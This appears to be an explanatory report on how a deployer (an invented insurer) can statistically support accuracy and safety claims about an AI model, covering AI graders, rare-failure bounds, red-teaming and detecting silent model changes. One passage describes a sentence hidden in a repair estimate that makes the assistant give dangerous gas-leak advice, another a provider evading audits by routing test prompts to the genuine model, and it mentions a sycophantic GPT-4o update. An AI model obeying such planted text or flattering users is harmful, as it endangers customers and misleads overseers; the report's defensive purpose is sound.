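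*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviews are similar. On 164 test pairs, the model correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The study applied the correction to a set of 65,704 pairs, which assumes that the error rates stay constant throughout. A test that small would be of little use to the insurer. With 91 of 94 correct, specificity could be as low as 91%, and the insurer's formula would already give an error rate of zero at 95%.

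### When people alone give a better answer

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval for the corrected rate that includes the uncertainty about the grader. For the insurer, this interval is about 2.5% to 5.2%. The employees' 1,000 grades alone give an error rate of 3.5%, with an interval of 2.5% to 4.8%. The corrected rate from the 20,000 machine verdicts is therefore slightly less precise than the rate from the human grades alone.

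Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected count beats human grades. The correction helps most when about half the answers are wrong, and least when errors are rare. At an error rate of 3.5%, their formula implies that a grader equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must recognise about 97% of each for the corrected count to beat human grades.

They also measured seven AI graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough for its corrected results to be more precise than human grades alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. A deployer therefore has to measure the grader on the task it will be used to grade.

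### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) makes better use of the same data by combining a small set of human labels with machine labels for a much larger set.

The employees found errors in 3.5% of the 1,000 answers they graded. The AI grader flagged 4.8% of the same answers and 5.0% of all 20,000. This suggests that the employees' sample happened to be slightly easier than average. PPI adds the difference between the AI grader's two rates to the employees' result: 3.5% + (5.0% − 4.8%) = 3.7%.

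A refinement called PPI++ multiplies that difference by a weight that depends on how closely the grader's verdicts follow the employees'. Here the weight is about 0.58, so the estimate becomes 3.6%. If the two sets of verdicts were unrelated, the weight would be about zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the insurer's human labels.

| Method | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
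| Employees alone, 1,000 answers | 3.5% | 2.5% to 4.8% |
| AI grader alone, 20,000 answers | 5.0% | 4.7% to 5.3% |
| AI grader with the Rogan–Gladen correction | 3.8% | 2.5% to 5.2% |
| PPI++ | 3.6% | 2.8% to 4.5% |

The AI grader alone gives the narrowest interval, but that interval contains none of the other three estimates. Of the other methods, PPI++ gives the most precise estimate, which supports "at least 95%" and rules out 98%.

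Arawjo gives a formula for how many human labels the combination is worth:

N_lab / (1 − ρ²(1 − N_lab/N))

N_lab is the number of human labels, N is the total number of answers, and ρ is the correlation between human and machine verdicts. For the insurer, ρ² is about 0.45, so its 1,000 labels give an estimate as precise as about 1,740 human labels would give alone. The extra 740 would have taken about 120 hours to grade. Arawjo suggests aiming for a ρ² of at least 0.4, and using only human labels if ρ² is below 0.2.

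The employees' sample must be random for this to work. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most work on PPI for AI evaluation assumes that earlier labels don't influence what people label next, although newer versions relax this assumption. If the insurer's employees started choosing answers because they looked suspicious, the ordinary calculation would be invalid. Arawjo also warns against using the same labels to adjust the grader's instructions and later to correct the grader, which would make it appear more accurate than it is.

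Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction remains unbiased when the human-labelled sample has a higher or lower share of errors than live traffic, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both. Standard PPI becomes biased when the shares differ. An insurer could therefore add known wrong answers to the sample to estimate sensitivity more precisely. These would have to be typical errors, because errors taken from complaints may be unusually obvious, which would make the grader seem more sensitive than it is.

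### How reliable AI graders are

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that most AI graders tended to prefer whichever answer they saw first, and that graders could also favour longer answers that were no better. Newer models still often disagree with people. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same answer as a human in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. Choosing the better of two answers is partly a matter of taste, so a grader that checks answers against a policy may do better.

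A grader may also give different verdicts on the same answer. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini reversed 8% of its verdicts at a temperature of 1, a setting that allows considerable randomness. An insurer trying to measure an error rate of 3.5% should grade some answers several times to see how often the verdict changes.

High agreement with people doesn't make a grader's raw count safe to use. The insurer's grader agrees with the employees on 97.3% of answers, with a kappa of 0.66, yet its raw error rate is about 40% above the PPI++ estimate. With so many machine verdicts, even a small bias can also look like a clear result. In Arawjo's simulations, a right-or-wrong grader with a kappa of 0.81 still led to false findings about 37% of the time, compared with the 5% a sound test would allow. For ratings on a scale, the risk was often highest at agreement levels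 that researchers call "almost perfect".

Arawjo illustrates this with an invented feedback tool. A new version writes shorter comments, and the grader, which tends to give longer comments higher scores, rates it 0.08 points below the old one on a 25-point scale. With 15 human labels for each version, PPI estimates that the new version is 1.43 points better. The same could happen to the insurer if release 5.1 gave shorter answers than release 5.0.

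Removing a suspected bias without checking it against human labels is risky. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* tested a length correction on a set of news summaries in which people also gave longer summaries higher scores. The correction made the grader worse at finding the best summaries, because length was partly a sign of quality.

The insurer also has to measure the grader's error rates again whenever it changes the assistant. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) summarises a grader's quality as s + c − 1, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a useless one. On maths questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.64 when it graded one model's answers and 0.67 when it graded another's. On biology questions, it scored 0.18 and 0.53. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models made the better one look clearly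 worse. If the insurer applied the error rates it measured on release 5.0 to release 5.1, it could mistake a decline for an improvement.

### Errors that surface months later

The employees judge whether an answer agrees with the policy, but a customer may not find out whether it does until the insurer decides her claim. Rao and colleagues note that the correct outcome is often delayed, costly to obtain or unavailable once a system is in use.

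Claims decisions are also a biased sample of the assistant's answers. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that her leak is covered, she may submit a claim and discover the mistake. But if it wrongly tells her that the leak isn't covered, she may pay for the repair herself and never submit a claim. An accuracy figure based on claims would therefore miss many of the errors that cost customers money and save the insurer money.

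The insurer can still use the decisions to check its graders. Perhaps 40 of the 1,000 graded answers lead to claims that staff have decided by the following June. If staff disagree with the graders on four of these, someone should find out whether the graders misread the policy, staff were generous, or new facts emerged. The insurer should also wait equally long after each month before counting that month's errors. By June, errors from October have had eight months to surface and errors from December only six, so December would look better even if the error rate were the same.

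### When staff may not read the conversations

Customers tell the assistant about burglaries, illnesses and when their house will be empty. Removing their names doesn't fully protect them. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of what someone did can help an outsider identify that person. They also cite legal limits on sharing activity logs that contain personal data, which would matter if the insurer hired an outside firm to do the grading.

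Removing more information can make an answer impossible to grade. If the software deletes all dates, the employees can't tell whether a house stood empty longer than the policy allows. The insurer could replace each date with the number of days since the start of the conversation, which preserves the length of the absence. If the employees still can't judge 30 of the 1,000 answers, the insurer should report that number, because leaving those answers out assumes they are as accurate as the rest.

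The insurer may still be allowed to run an AI grader on conversations that customers don't let staff read, using its own computers and keeping only the totals. If the grader flags 5% of answers to customers who agreed to staff review and 8% of answers to those who didn't, the insurer has reason to suspect that the second group gets worse answers. Equal rates would be reassuring, though the grader could be less accurate for one group. If the insurer isn't allowed to run the grader on those conversations, it should limit claim A to customers who agreed to staff review.

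## Substantiating claims that a failure is very rare

The insurer could estimate its accuracy from 1,000 graded answers because 35 of them were wrong. For claim C, "Dangerous advice occurs less than once in 100,000 conversations", a sample of that size would almost certainly contain no failures, whether or not the claim is true. The insurer therefore has to work out how much it can conclude from finding no failures.

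### What a clean record supports

Suppose each conversation has the same chance p of containing dangerous advice, independently of the others. The chance that n conversations all turn out safe is (1 − p)^n. The insurer looks for the value of p at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher than 3/n, the chance of a clean record would be below 5%, so the insurer can rule out higher rates with 95% confidence.

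For claim C, 3/n has to equal 1/100,000, so n is 300,000. The insurer needs more conversations if its check misses some failures or if it finds one:

| Result of the check | Conversations needed |
|---|---|
| No failures, and the check catches all of them | 300,000 |
| No failures, but the check catches only 80% | 375,000 |
| One failure, and the check catches all of them | 474,000 |

Even a system that meets the claim may fail at least once in the sample. If the true rate is 1 in 300,000, the chance of finding no failures in 300,000 conversations is only 37%. If the true rate is 1 in a million, the chance is 74%.

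The calculation concerns the release's underlying rate of dangerous advice, which determines the risk to the next customer. If the insurer checked every conversation in a quarter perfectly, it would know exactly how many had contained dangerous advice, but it still wouldn't know the underlying rate. A release that occasionally gives dangerous advice can, by chance, give none in a particular quarter.

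Conversations also have to be independent. After a storm, 500 customers may ask nearly the same question, and if the assistant's answer is dangerous, many of them will receive it. The 500 conversations then provide much less evidence than 500 unrelated ones. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines what an assessor can conclude when independence is in doubt, and finds that consecutive failures call for more additional testing than separate ones.

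A typical safety test has far fewer than 300,000 conversations. If a model passes 5,000 test cases without a failure, the result supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 60 per 100,000. At 200,000 conversations a month, that rate would allow up to 120 dangerous conversations. Even this limit holds only if the test cases are a random sample of what customers ask.

Running 100 prompts 50 times each produces 5,000 results but covers only 100 situations. Running each prompt only once can miss failures, because a model can answer safely the first time and dangerously the tenth. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found such failures even when the prompt and settings stayed the same, and found that tests with few repeats underestimated how often they happened.

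*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a published "0%" may not mean no failures. Two failures in 5,000 cases is 0.04%, which rounds to 0.0%, but the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 126 per 100,000, compared with 60 for no failures.

### Why testing alone runs out

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies the same calculation to self-driving cars. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars are no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, during which about 96 people would die at the 2013 rate.

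Kalra and Paddock conclude that companies can't establish a low death rate by test driving before release, though a few million miles could be enough to establish a low injury rate, because injuries are more common. The insurer has plenty of conversations, since it accumulates 300,000 in six weeks, but dangerous advice, unlike a fatal crash, can go unnoticed until a qualified person reads it. Reading 300,000 conversations at two minutes each would take 10,000 hours.

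Littlewood and Strigini had already made a more general argument about complex software in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). If a program has run for a time t without failing and nothing else is known about it, they calculate that its chance of running for a further time s without failing is t/(t + s). Its chance of getting through another period as long as the first is therefore only 50%. By the same reasoning, after 300,000 safe conversations there is an even chance that the next 300,000 will include a dangerous one.

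Some aircraft systems are required to fail less than once in a billion hours. Without other evidence, a system would have to run for a billion hours without failing to have even odds of running another billion without failing. Littlewood and Strigini considered what else could support such a claim, including good development methods and backup systems, and concluded that the combined evidence was still far too weak.

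In a retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that how rare a failure anyone can substantiate depends on the system and the available evidence. They deny having set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, although people often cite them for one. They add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible, so the bigger question is often whether the test judges results correctly. The insurer could simulate a million conversations in a weekend, but if its AI grader doesn't recognise carbon monoxide hazards, a clean result would provide no evidence about how the system handles them.

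### Starting with some confidence

The insurer may have reasons to expect a low failure rate before it counts any failures. Conservative Bayesian inference combines these reasons with a record of no failures. It needs only a statement such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in a million", whereas an ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a full prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. Of all the prior distributions that fit the statement, the conservative method uses the one least favourable to the claim.

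If θ is the prior confidence that the rate is at most a goal ε, and p is the higher limit that the insurer wants to claim, then after n safe conversations the odds in favour of the claim are at least:

θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If the insurer starts with 90% confidence that the system meets a goal of 1 in a million, it needs about 83,000 safe conversations to support claim C, instead of 300,000. With only 10% prior confidence, it needs about 571,000.

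*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) found a similar spread for self-driving cars. Someone already 90% confident that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers would need 69 million miles without a death to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers, while someone 10% confident would need 476 million. With either prior, no amount of driving could show that the cars were more than a hundred times safer.

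The prior therefore needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this evidence could come from relatively simple safety systems that engineers can verify separately. The insurer has one such system, the software that shows fixed instructions when a customer mentions gas, but it doesn't cover the other hazards. A good record with earlier releases gives only limited support. If five releases all met the target, Littlewood and Strigini's formula for n successes in n attempts, (n + 1)/(n + 2), gives an 86% chance that the sixth does too. This assumes that the releases are similar and that the insurer knows all five met the target.

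Bloomfield and Rushby describe how to build such a claim in stages. If an assessor is 95% confident that a system has no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. The company can start with a claim about the first year, then use that year's record to support a longer one. Early users face more uncertainty, so the risk must be tolerable at the start. The method also assumes that the future resembles the past, and software updates or new security threats can make that assumption false. Nobody could justifiably be 95% confident that a language model has no faults, so the insurer can't apply the tenfold multiplier to the assistant as a whole.

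### When a new release resets the count

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a test is evidence only about the version tested. An insurer that changes its assistant every month therefore gets at most 200,000 conversations per release. Even if it checks them all and finds no failures, it can claim only that the failure rate is below 1.5 per 100,000.

A repair also creates a new version, so if the insurer finds one dangerous answer and fixes the cause, it can't delete the failure from the count and continue counting. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad fix can reduce reliability by any amount, and that only a long period of use without failure can show that the fix did no harm.

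Evidence gathered before a system's operating conditions change may still count in part afterwards. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested in winter and then used in summer, where the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. There, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure count for about as much as 120 summer ones, and beyond a certain point further winter driving adds almost nothing.

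The car's software doesn't change in that example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. The insurer shouldn't assume that conversations with release 5.0 are worth 12% as much for release 5.1. It would first need evidence that the new release is no worse. A release that is better on average could still be worse at recognising a gas leak.

### Reading the risky conversations first

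Only about 30,000 of the insurer's conversations each quarter, or 5%, concern an urgent hazard. Reviewers could read all of these and a random sample of one in 50 of the other 570,000. To estimate the overall failure rate, the insurer would count each failure in the sample as 50. The reading would take about 1,400 hours, compared with 20,000 for all of the quarter's conversations.

Suppose the reviewers find no dangerous advice in either group. The 30,000 hazard conversations are then evidence that the rate among customers with urgent hazards is below 10 per 100,000. But the second group contains only 11,400 conversations, so its rate could be as high as 26 per 100,000. The overall rate could therefore be about 25 per 100,000, far above the rate in claim C.

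Oversampling can support claim C only if the insurer has another reason to believe that dangerous advice almost never occurs outside the oversampled conversations. That belief is wrong if a customer asks how to dry out a room and the assistant suggests using a barbecue indoors to do it.

The insurer should also record the type of each failure. Telling a customer to leave the house unnecessarily is much less serious than telling her to stay during a gas leak. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studied the same problem in software that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene. It found that logs without the type of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

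### Safeguards that fail together

The miss rates of two safeguards can be multiplied only if the safeguards fail independently. If they do, and each misses 1 in 100 dangerous drafts, only 1 in 10,000 gets past both. Littlewood and Strigini explain that safeguards often don't fail independently, even when separate teams build them, because an input that is hard for one is often hard for the other.

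Suppose 99% of dangerous drafts are easy to recognise, and each of the insurer's two safeguards misses 1 in 1,000 of these. The other 1% are hard to recognise, and each safeguard misses half of them. Overall, each safeguard misses about 0.6% of dangerous drafts. Multiplying the two overall rates predicts that about 1 dangerous draft in 28,000 gets past both safeguards. The actual rate is about 1 in 400, because a quarter of the hard drafts get past both.

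Safeguards that use the same language model are especially likely to share weaknesses. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper whose example is a caregiving robot, notes that joint failures are easier to bound when one safeguard shares no parameters with the model. The insurer can therefore combine an AI filter with a fixed rule and measure how often both miss the same faulty draft, a rate that can't be calculated from separate test scores for each safeguard.

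### Near misses

A near miss is a failure that a safeguard stopped or that happened to do no harm, such as a dangerous draft that the filter blocked. Near misses are more common than dangerous advice that reaches a customer, so the insurer can detect a change sooner by counting them. If the filter blocks 40 dangerous drafts in October and 90 in November, something has probably changed.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) uses failures of individual safeguards to update a model of the whole system's risk. In one of its examples, the updated risk exceeds the target even though no harm may have been observed. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect.

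To turn a near-miss count into a rate of dangerous advice, the insurer would have to know what share of dangerous drafts the filter misses, and that share can change. A falling count could mean the model has improved or the filter has become worse at recognising danger. Rewarding staff for a low count would also give them a reason to weaken the filter. Near misses are a good reason to investigate or withdraw claim C, but a low count can't establish the claim.

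### People who try to cause the failure

A failure rate measured on ordinary traffic depends on how often customers write each kind of message, so it doesn't apply to someone who chooses messages to cause a failure. Suppose a strange sentence that ordinary customers never write always makes the assistant advise relighting the boiler during a gas leak. The insurer could check 300,000 conversations and not find this failure, while an attacker who knew the sentence could cause it every time.

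If the attacker is a customer who wants an embarrassing screenshot, the bad advice may endanger nobody. But someone could hide the sentence in a repair estimate that the assistant reads from another customer's file. That customer would have done nothing unusual, so the insurer can't dismiss attacks as the attacker's own problem.

In adversarial testing, also known as red-teaming, people or software deliberately try to make a system fail. One success proves that the failure is possible. If every attempt fails, the insurer learns that these testers didn't find a way with the time and access they had. The insurer can't put the number of attempts into the 3/n formula, because testers choose their attempts and learn from earlier ones. A thousand variations on one idea may provide little more evidence than a few.

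Published counts also measure different things. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* compares results from several developers. OpenAI's results came from repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic's counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each. Google's Gemini report counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 5 to 30 attempts succeeded.

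*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) bases the required number of clean attempts on how bad a wrong decision would be. In its example, a regulator starts with even odds that a model is unsafe and thinks releasing an unsafe one would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator needs 915 clean attempts at a harm rate of 1 in 100, but 92,097 at 1 in 10,000. Existing tests can reach the first number but not the second. Reaching either number would not protect against a kind of attack that nobody tried.

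A time-limited test can still support a factual statement about who tested which release, what access they had, how long they spent and what they found. The insurer can make a failure to find weaknesses more informative by planting ten in a test copy. If the testers find nine of them but no others, that is stronger evidence that few others remain than if they find only two. The insurer should run this test before it starts counting ordinary conversations, because fixing any weakness creates a new release.

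### A version of claim C that the insurer could defend

Suppose reviewers read all 30,000 conversations with release 5.1 about urgent hazards and find no dangerous advice. To measure how much they miss, the insurer has hidden 100 realistic examples of dangerous advice among the conversations, and the reviewers catch 92. The 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from 85% to 96%.

At the lower end, reading 30,000 conversations is worth a perfect check of 25,500. If the true rate were 1 in 5,000, the reviewers would then have about a 0.6% chance of finding nothing. Allowing another 2.5% for the chance that they catch fewer than 85%, the total stays below 5%. The insurer could publish this:

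"From 1 October to 31 December 2026, our software identified 30,000 conversations with release 5.1 as about urgent hazards such as gas, electricity or a ceiling that might collapse. Qualified safety reviewers from outside our product team read all of them and found no dangerous advice. Allowing for what reviewers may miss, we have 95% confidence that release 5.1 gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 5,000 such conversations under the same conditions. This figure doesn't cover other conversations or deliberate attempts to elicit dangerous advice. In September, four specialists each spent 40 hours making such attempts on this release, and none succeeded."

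Conversations about urgent hazards make up one twentieth of the total. If dangerous advice occurred only in these conversations, a rate below 1 in 5,000 among them would mean an overall rate below 1 in 100,000, as claim C originally stated. The insurer can't show that dangerous advice never occurs in the others, so it should publish only the narrower claim about urgent hazards.

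## Knowing when the evidence no longer applies

By January the insurer has two results for release 5.1 of its assistant. At least 95% of the assistant's answers about cover were correct, and it gives dangerous advice in fewer than 1 in 5,000 conversations about urgent hazards. Both results come from conversations between October and December. The evidence supports applying them to the assistant in January only if its configuration and operating domain are still much the same, though a customer who sees the results then will assume they describe the assistant she is using.

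### What can change

| What changes | Example | Who knows about it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The provider puts a newer model behind the same name | The provider |
| Instructions | An employee adds "keep answers under 100 words" | The insurer |
| Tools | The document service starts returning summaries instead of full text | The insurer or its supplier |
| Retrieved data | New policy wording takes effect on 1 January | The insurer |
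| Filters | A stricter filter makes the assistant refuse more questions | Whoever runs the filter |
| Serving software | The provider stores the model's numbers less precisely to save memory | The provider |
| Users | A storm brings thousands of questions about floods | Nobody, until someone looks at the questions |

Release numbers identify the insurer's own changes only if everyone follows the procedure. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, recount three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions reached users of Grok, the chatbot on X. Its developer blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third. The insurer's software can detect unapproved changes by hashing the live instructions every hour and comparing the result with the hash of the approved version.

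New data can make a correct answer wrong even if the answer stays the same. For example, if an insurance policy covers leaks from washing machines in December but excludes them from January, "yes, that's covered" becomes wrong when the new wording takes effect.

Changes at the provider are harder to notice, because the insurer sees only the model's replies.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and September 2025, some users of Claude got worse answers even though Anthropic hadn't changed the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the problem to three faults in the systems that serve the model.

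The first fault began on 5 August, when Anthropic's software started sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change in how the company spread traffic across its servers caused more requests to be misrouted, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because the software tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server.

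The second fault, which began on 25 August, occasionally made the model produce text that didn't belong, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer. The third came from code meant to improve how the model chooses its next word. That code exposed an older error in a compiler, the program that translates code for the company's chips, and as a result the model sometimes failed to consider the most likely word.

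Anthropic's usual checks, including benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to a small group, didn't reveal the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users had complained since early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from normal variation and began investigating only late in the month. Anthropic announced on 12 September, in the public incident notice *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes. A deployer that relied on such notices would have waited more than five weeks after the first fault began.

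Suppose the same routing error sent 16% of the insurer's requests to the wrong servers, and accuracy on those requests fell from 96.5% to 90%. Overall accuracy would fall only to about 95.5%, which is easy to miss, but customers stuck on the wrong servers would get nearly three times as many wrong answers as before.

The faults also affected some sellers of the same model much more than others. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's Bedrock service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. If the insurer tests a model through one seller and then buys it through another, it has changed the configuration.

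### Checking for a different model

The simplest protection is a pinned version, a dated or numbered model name that the provider promises not to change. Without a pin, the provider can update a model under the same name, as OpenAI did with its sycophantic GPT-4o. But a pin usually covers only the model, not the software that serves it, so it wouldn't have helped with the faults in Anthropic's serving software. Providers also retire old versions. In January 2026 Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a larger model. It recorded the change in its public changelog, so a deployer should have someone read its providers' changelogs.

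Asking the model what it is doesn't help much. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that models could often name their family but gave their size or numerical precision correctly less than 5% of the time. An instruction such as "You are LLaMA" made other models misidentify themselves.

A deployer can instead compare the model's replies over time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. Suppose the insurer sends the same 25 prompts ten times each in October and again in January. Its software compares pairs of replies to the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. If nothing has changed, an October reply should match a January reply about as well as two October replies match each other, or two January ones. The test measures the difference like this:

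difference = (average match within October) + (average match within January) − 2 × (average match between the months)

To check whether chance could explain the difference, the software shuffles the replies between the two months many times and recalculates the difference each time. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a difference at least as large as the real one, the software reports a change.

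With an average of ten replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected a change about three times in four. The changes included watermarks (hidden patterns that identify AI-written text) and quantization (storing a model's numbers less precisely). The test was much less likely to detect the mildest quantization, from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services that hosted Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than $1 per audit. Eleven gave replies detectably different from those of Meta's published model files. Together AI's services all passed. Liang co-founded that company, which the authors disclose.

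A detected difference doesn't mean the answers are worse. On a set of programming problems, services whose replies differed more also tended to differ more in accuracy, but the relationship was only moderate. The insurer should therefore treat an alarm as a reason to grade new answers.

Passing the test doesn't prove that nothing changed either. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), an audit of companies that resell access to well-known models, warns against treating a pass as a certificate, because the test covers only the sampled prompts. Cai and colleagues also found the test weaker than Gao's results suggest. For the smaller models they tried, it detected quantization less than 20% of the time. When a provider served 20% of replies from a quantized copy and the rest from the genuine model, the test detected the substitution about as often as it raised false alarms.

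A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. The insurer can make this harder by writing its own prompts, sending them from an ordinary account and spreading them through normal traffic.

Programs that identify a model by its writing style did no better than guessing at telling a quantized copy from the original. Benchmarks barely distinguished them either. For example, one Llama model scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test, and its quantized copy scored 77.8%. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a newer statistical test to detect quantization, extra training and replacement with another model.

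### Cheap probes that run all year

Model Equality Testing is cheap to run once, but running it every hour would cost about $146 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $0.14 for an alternative developed by Chauvin and colleagues, according to their estimates. Their method sends the letter "x" and records the probabilities the model assigns to the most likely first tokens of its reply. These vary slightly even when nothing has changed, so the method compares averages over several requests. In laboratory tests, it could detect a single step of extra training. They used it to check 189 services every hour for more than four months. At one hosting company, Fireworks, they found nine likely changes across 14 services, equivalent to 2.2 per service per year.

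The method needs token probabilities, which only 23% of the services that could be reached provided. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid this requirement by looking for "border inputs", short prompts for which the model is almost equally likely to start its answer with either of two words. At the lowest temperature setting, a model normally gives the same first word every time, but for a border input it can give either, and a tiny change in the model can make one of them clearly more likely.

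They monitored 53 services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these changes, the redirection of a Mistral model. Hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 per service per year. In a larger search of 131 inexpensive services, they found border inputs for only 78%, so the method won't work everywhere.

Probes this small can easily miss a fault that affects few requests. The 53-service study used five prompts with three replies each, or 15 requests a day. If a fault misroutes 0.8% of requests at random, all 15 will reach the right servers on about 89% of days. The probes also test only the rented model, not the insurer's instructions or document service. The insurer should therefore also send a few dozen complete questions through the whole assistant every day, using a test customer whose file never changes.

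### Proof from hardware or mathematics

All these methods use replies to infer which model produced them. A provider can offer more direct evidence by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that the machine's operator can't secretly alter. In a process called attestation, the hardware calculates and signs a hash of the software and the model file. If the insurer recorded this hash when it tested the assistant, it can check that later answers come from the same software and model.

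The insurer then has to trust the chip's maker instead of the provider's word. It also needs to know what software the hash represents, which is why Cai and colleagues call for open-source components. They measured how much the protection slowed a small Llama model on one Nvidia chip. With 64 simultaneous requests, it reduced total output by less than 3% and raised the wait for the first token from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With a single request, output fell by 15%. The biggest obstacle is that a customer can't add attestation from outside, so the provider has to offer it.

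A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular output, which anyone can check without seeing the model's numbers. It doesn't require trusting a chip maker, but it takes far more computing. Gao and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which one proof for a small image-recognition network took 41 minutes. Cai and colleagues, writing in 2025, still describe the overhead for large language models as substantial.

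Neither method shows that the answers are good. If the insurer had tested a model served with a faulty compiler, attestation would confirm that the same fault was still there. A proof that the tested model told a customer her flood damage was covered doesn't show that her policy covers it.

### When the questions change

Accuracy can also fall while the configuration stays the same. Drift is a change over time in inputs or behaviour that makes earlier measurements unrepresentative. The insurer's autumn average of 96.5% combined 87% accuracy on flood questions, which made up 5% of the total, with 97% on the rest. If a wet January raises the share of flood questions to 25%, the average falls to 94.5%, below the published "at least 95%", even though accuracy on each kind of question hasn't changed.

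The insurer can detect this without grading any answers, by counting the questions on each subject every day and recalculating average accuracy with each subject's new share of questions. This works only if accuracy within each subject hasn't changed, which the insurer can check only by grading new answers.

The number of answers it has to grade depends on how small a fall it wants to notice. For a fall from p₀ to p₁, the approximate number is:

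n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁))²

The figure 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm in a test that checks only for a fall, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. For a fall from 96.5% to 94.5%, n is about 610 answers, which take roughly 100 hours to grade. This assumes the 96.5% is known exactly. If it is also estimated from a sample, the insurer needs about 1,330 graded answers from each period.

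A sample of 100 answers is too small for this purpose, because the insurer would notice the same fall less than one time in five.

### Checking every week

Suppose the insurer grades a new sample every week and tests each one at the 5% level. Even if accuracy never changes, the insurer has about a 93% chance (1 − 0.95^52) of at least one false alarm in a year, and on average it will get between two and three. Staff who keep investigating false alarms may stop taking alarms seriously.

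The insurer could make each weekly test stricter so that the chance of any false alarm in the year stays at 5%. It would then need about 1,450 graded answers every week to keep an 80% chance of noticing the fall that week.

A better solution is to accumulate evidence under a rule that allows continual checking. Imagine that the insurer starts with $1 and bets on each graded answer that the error rate has risen from 3.5% to 5.5%. It multiplies its money by 5.5/3.5 (about 1.57) for each wrong answer and by 94.5/96.5 (about 0.98) for each right one. If the error rate is still 3.5%, the bet is fair, so the money does not grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. The insurer can therefore check after every answer and raise an alarm at $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm however long it continues.

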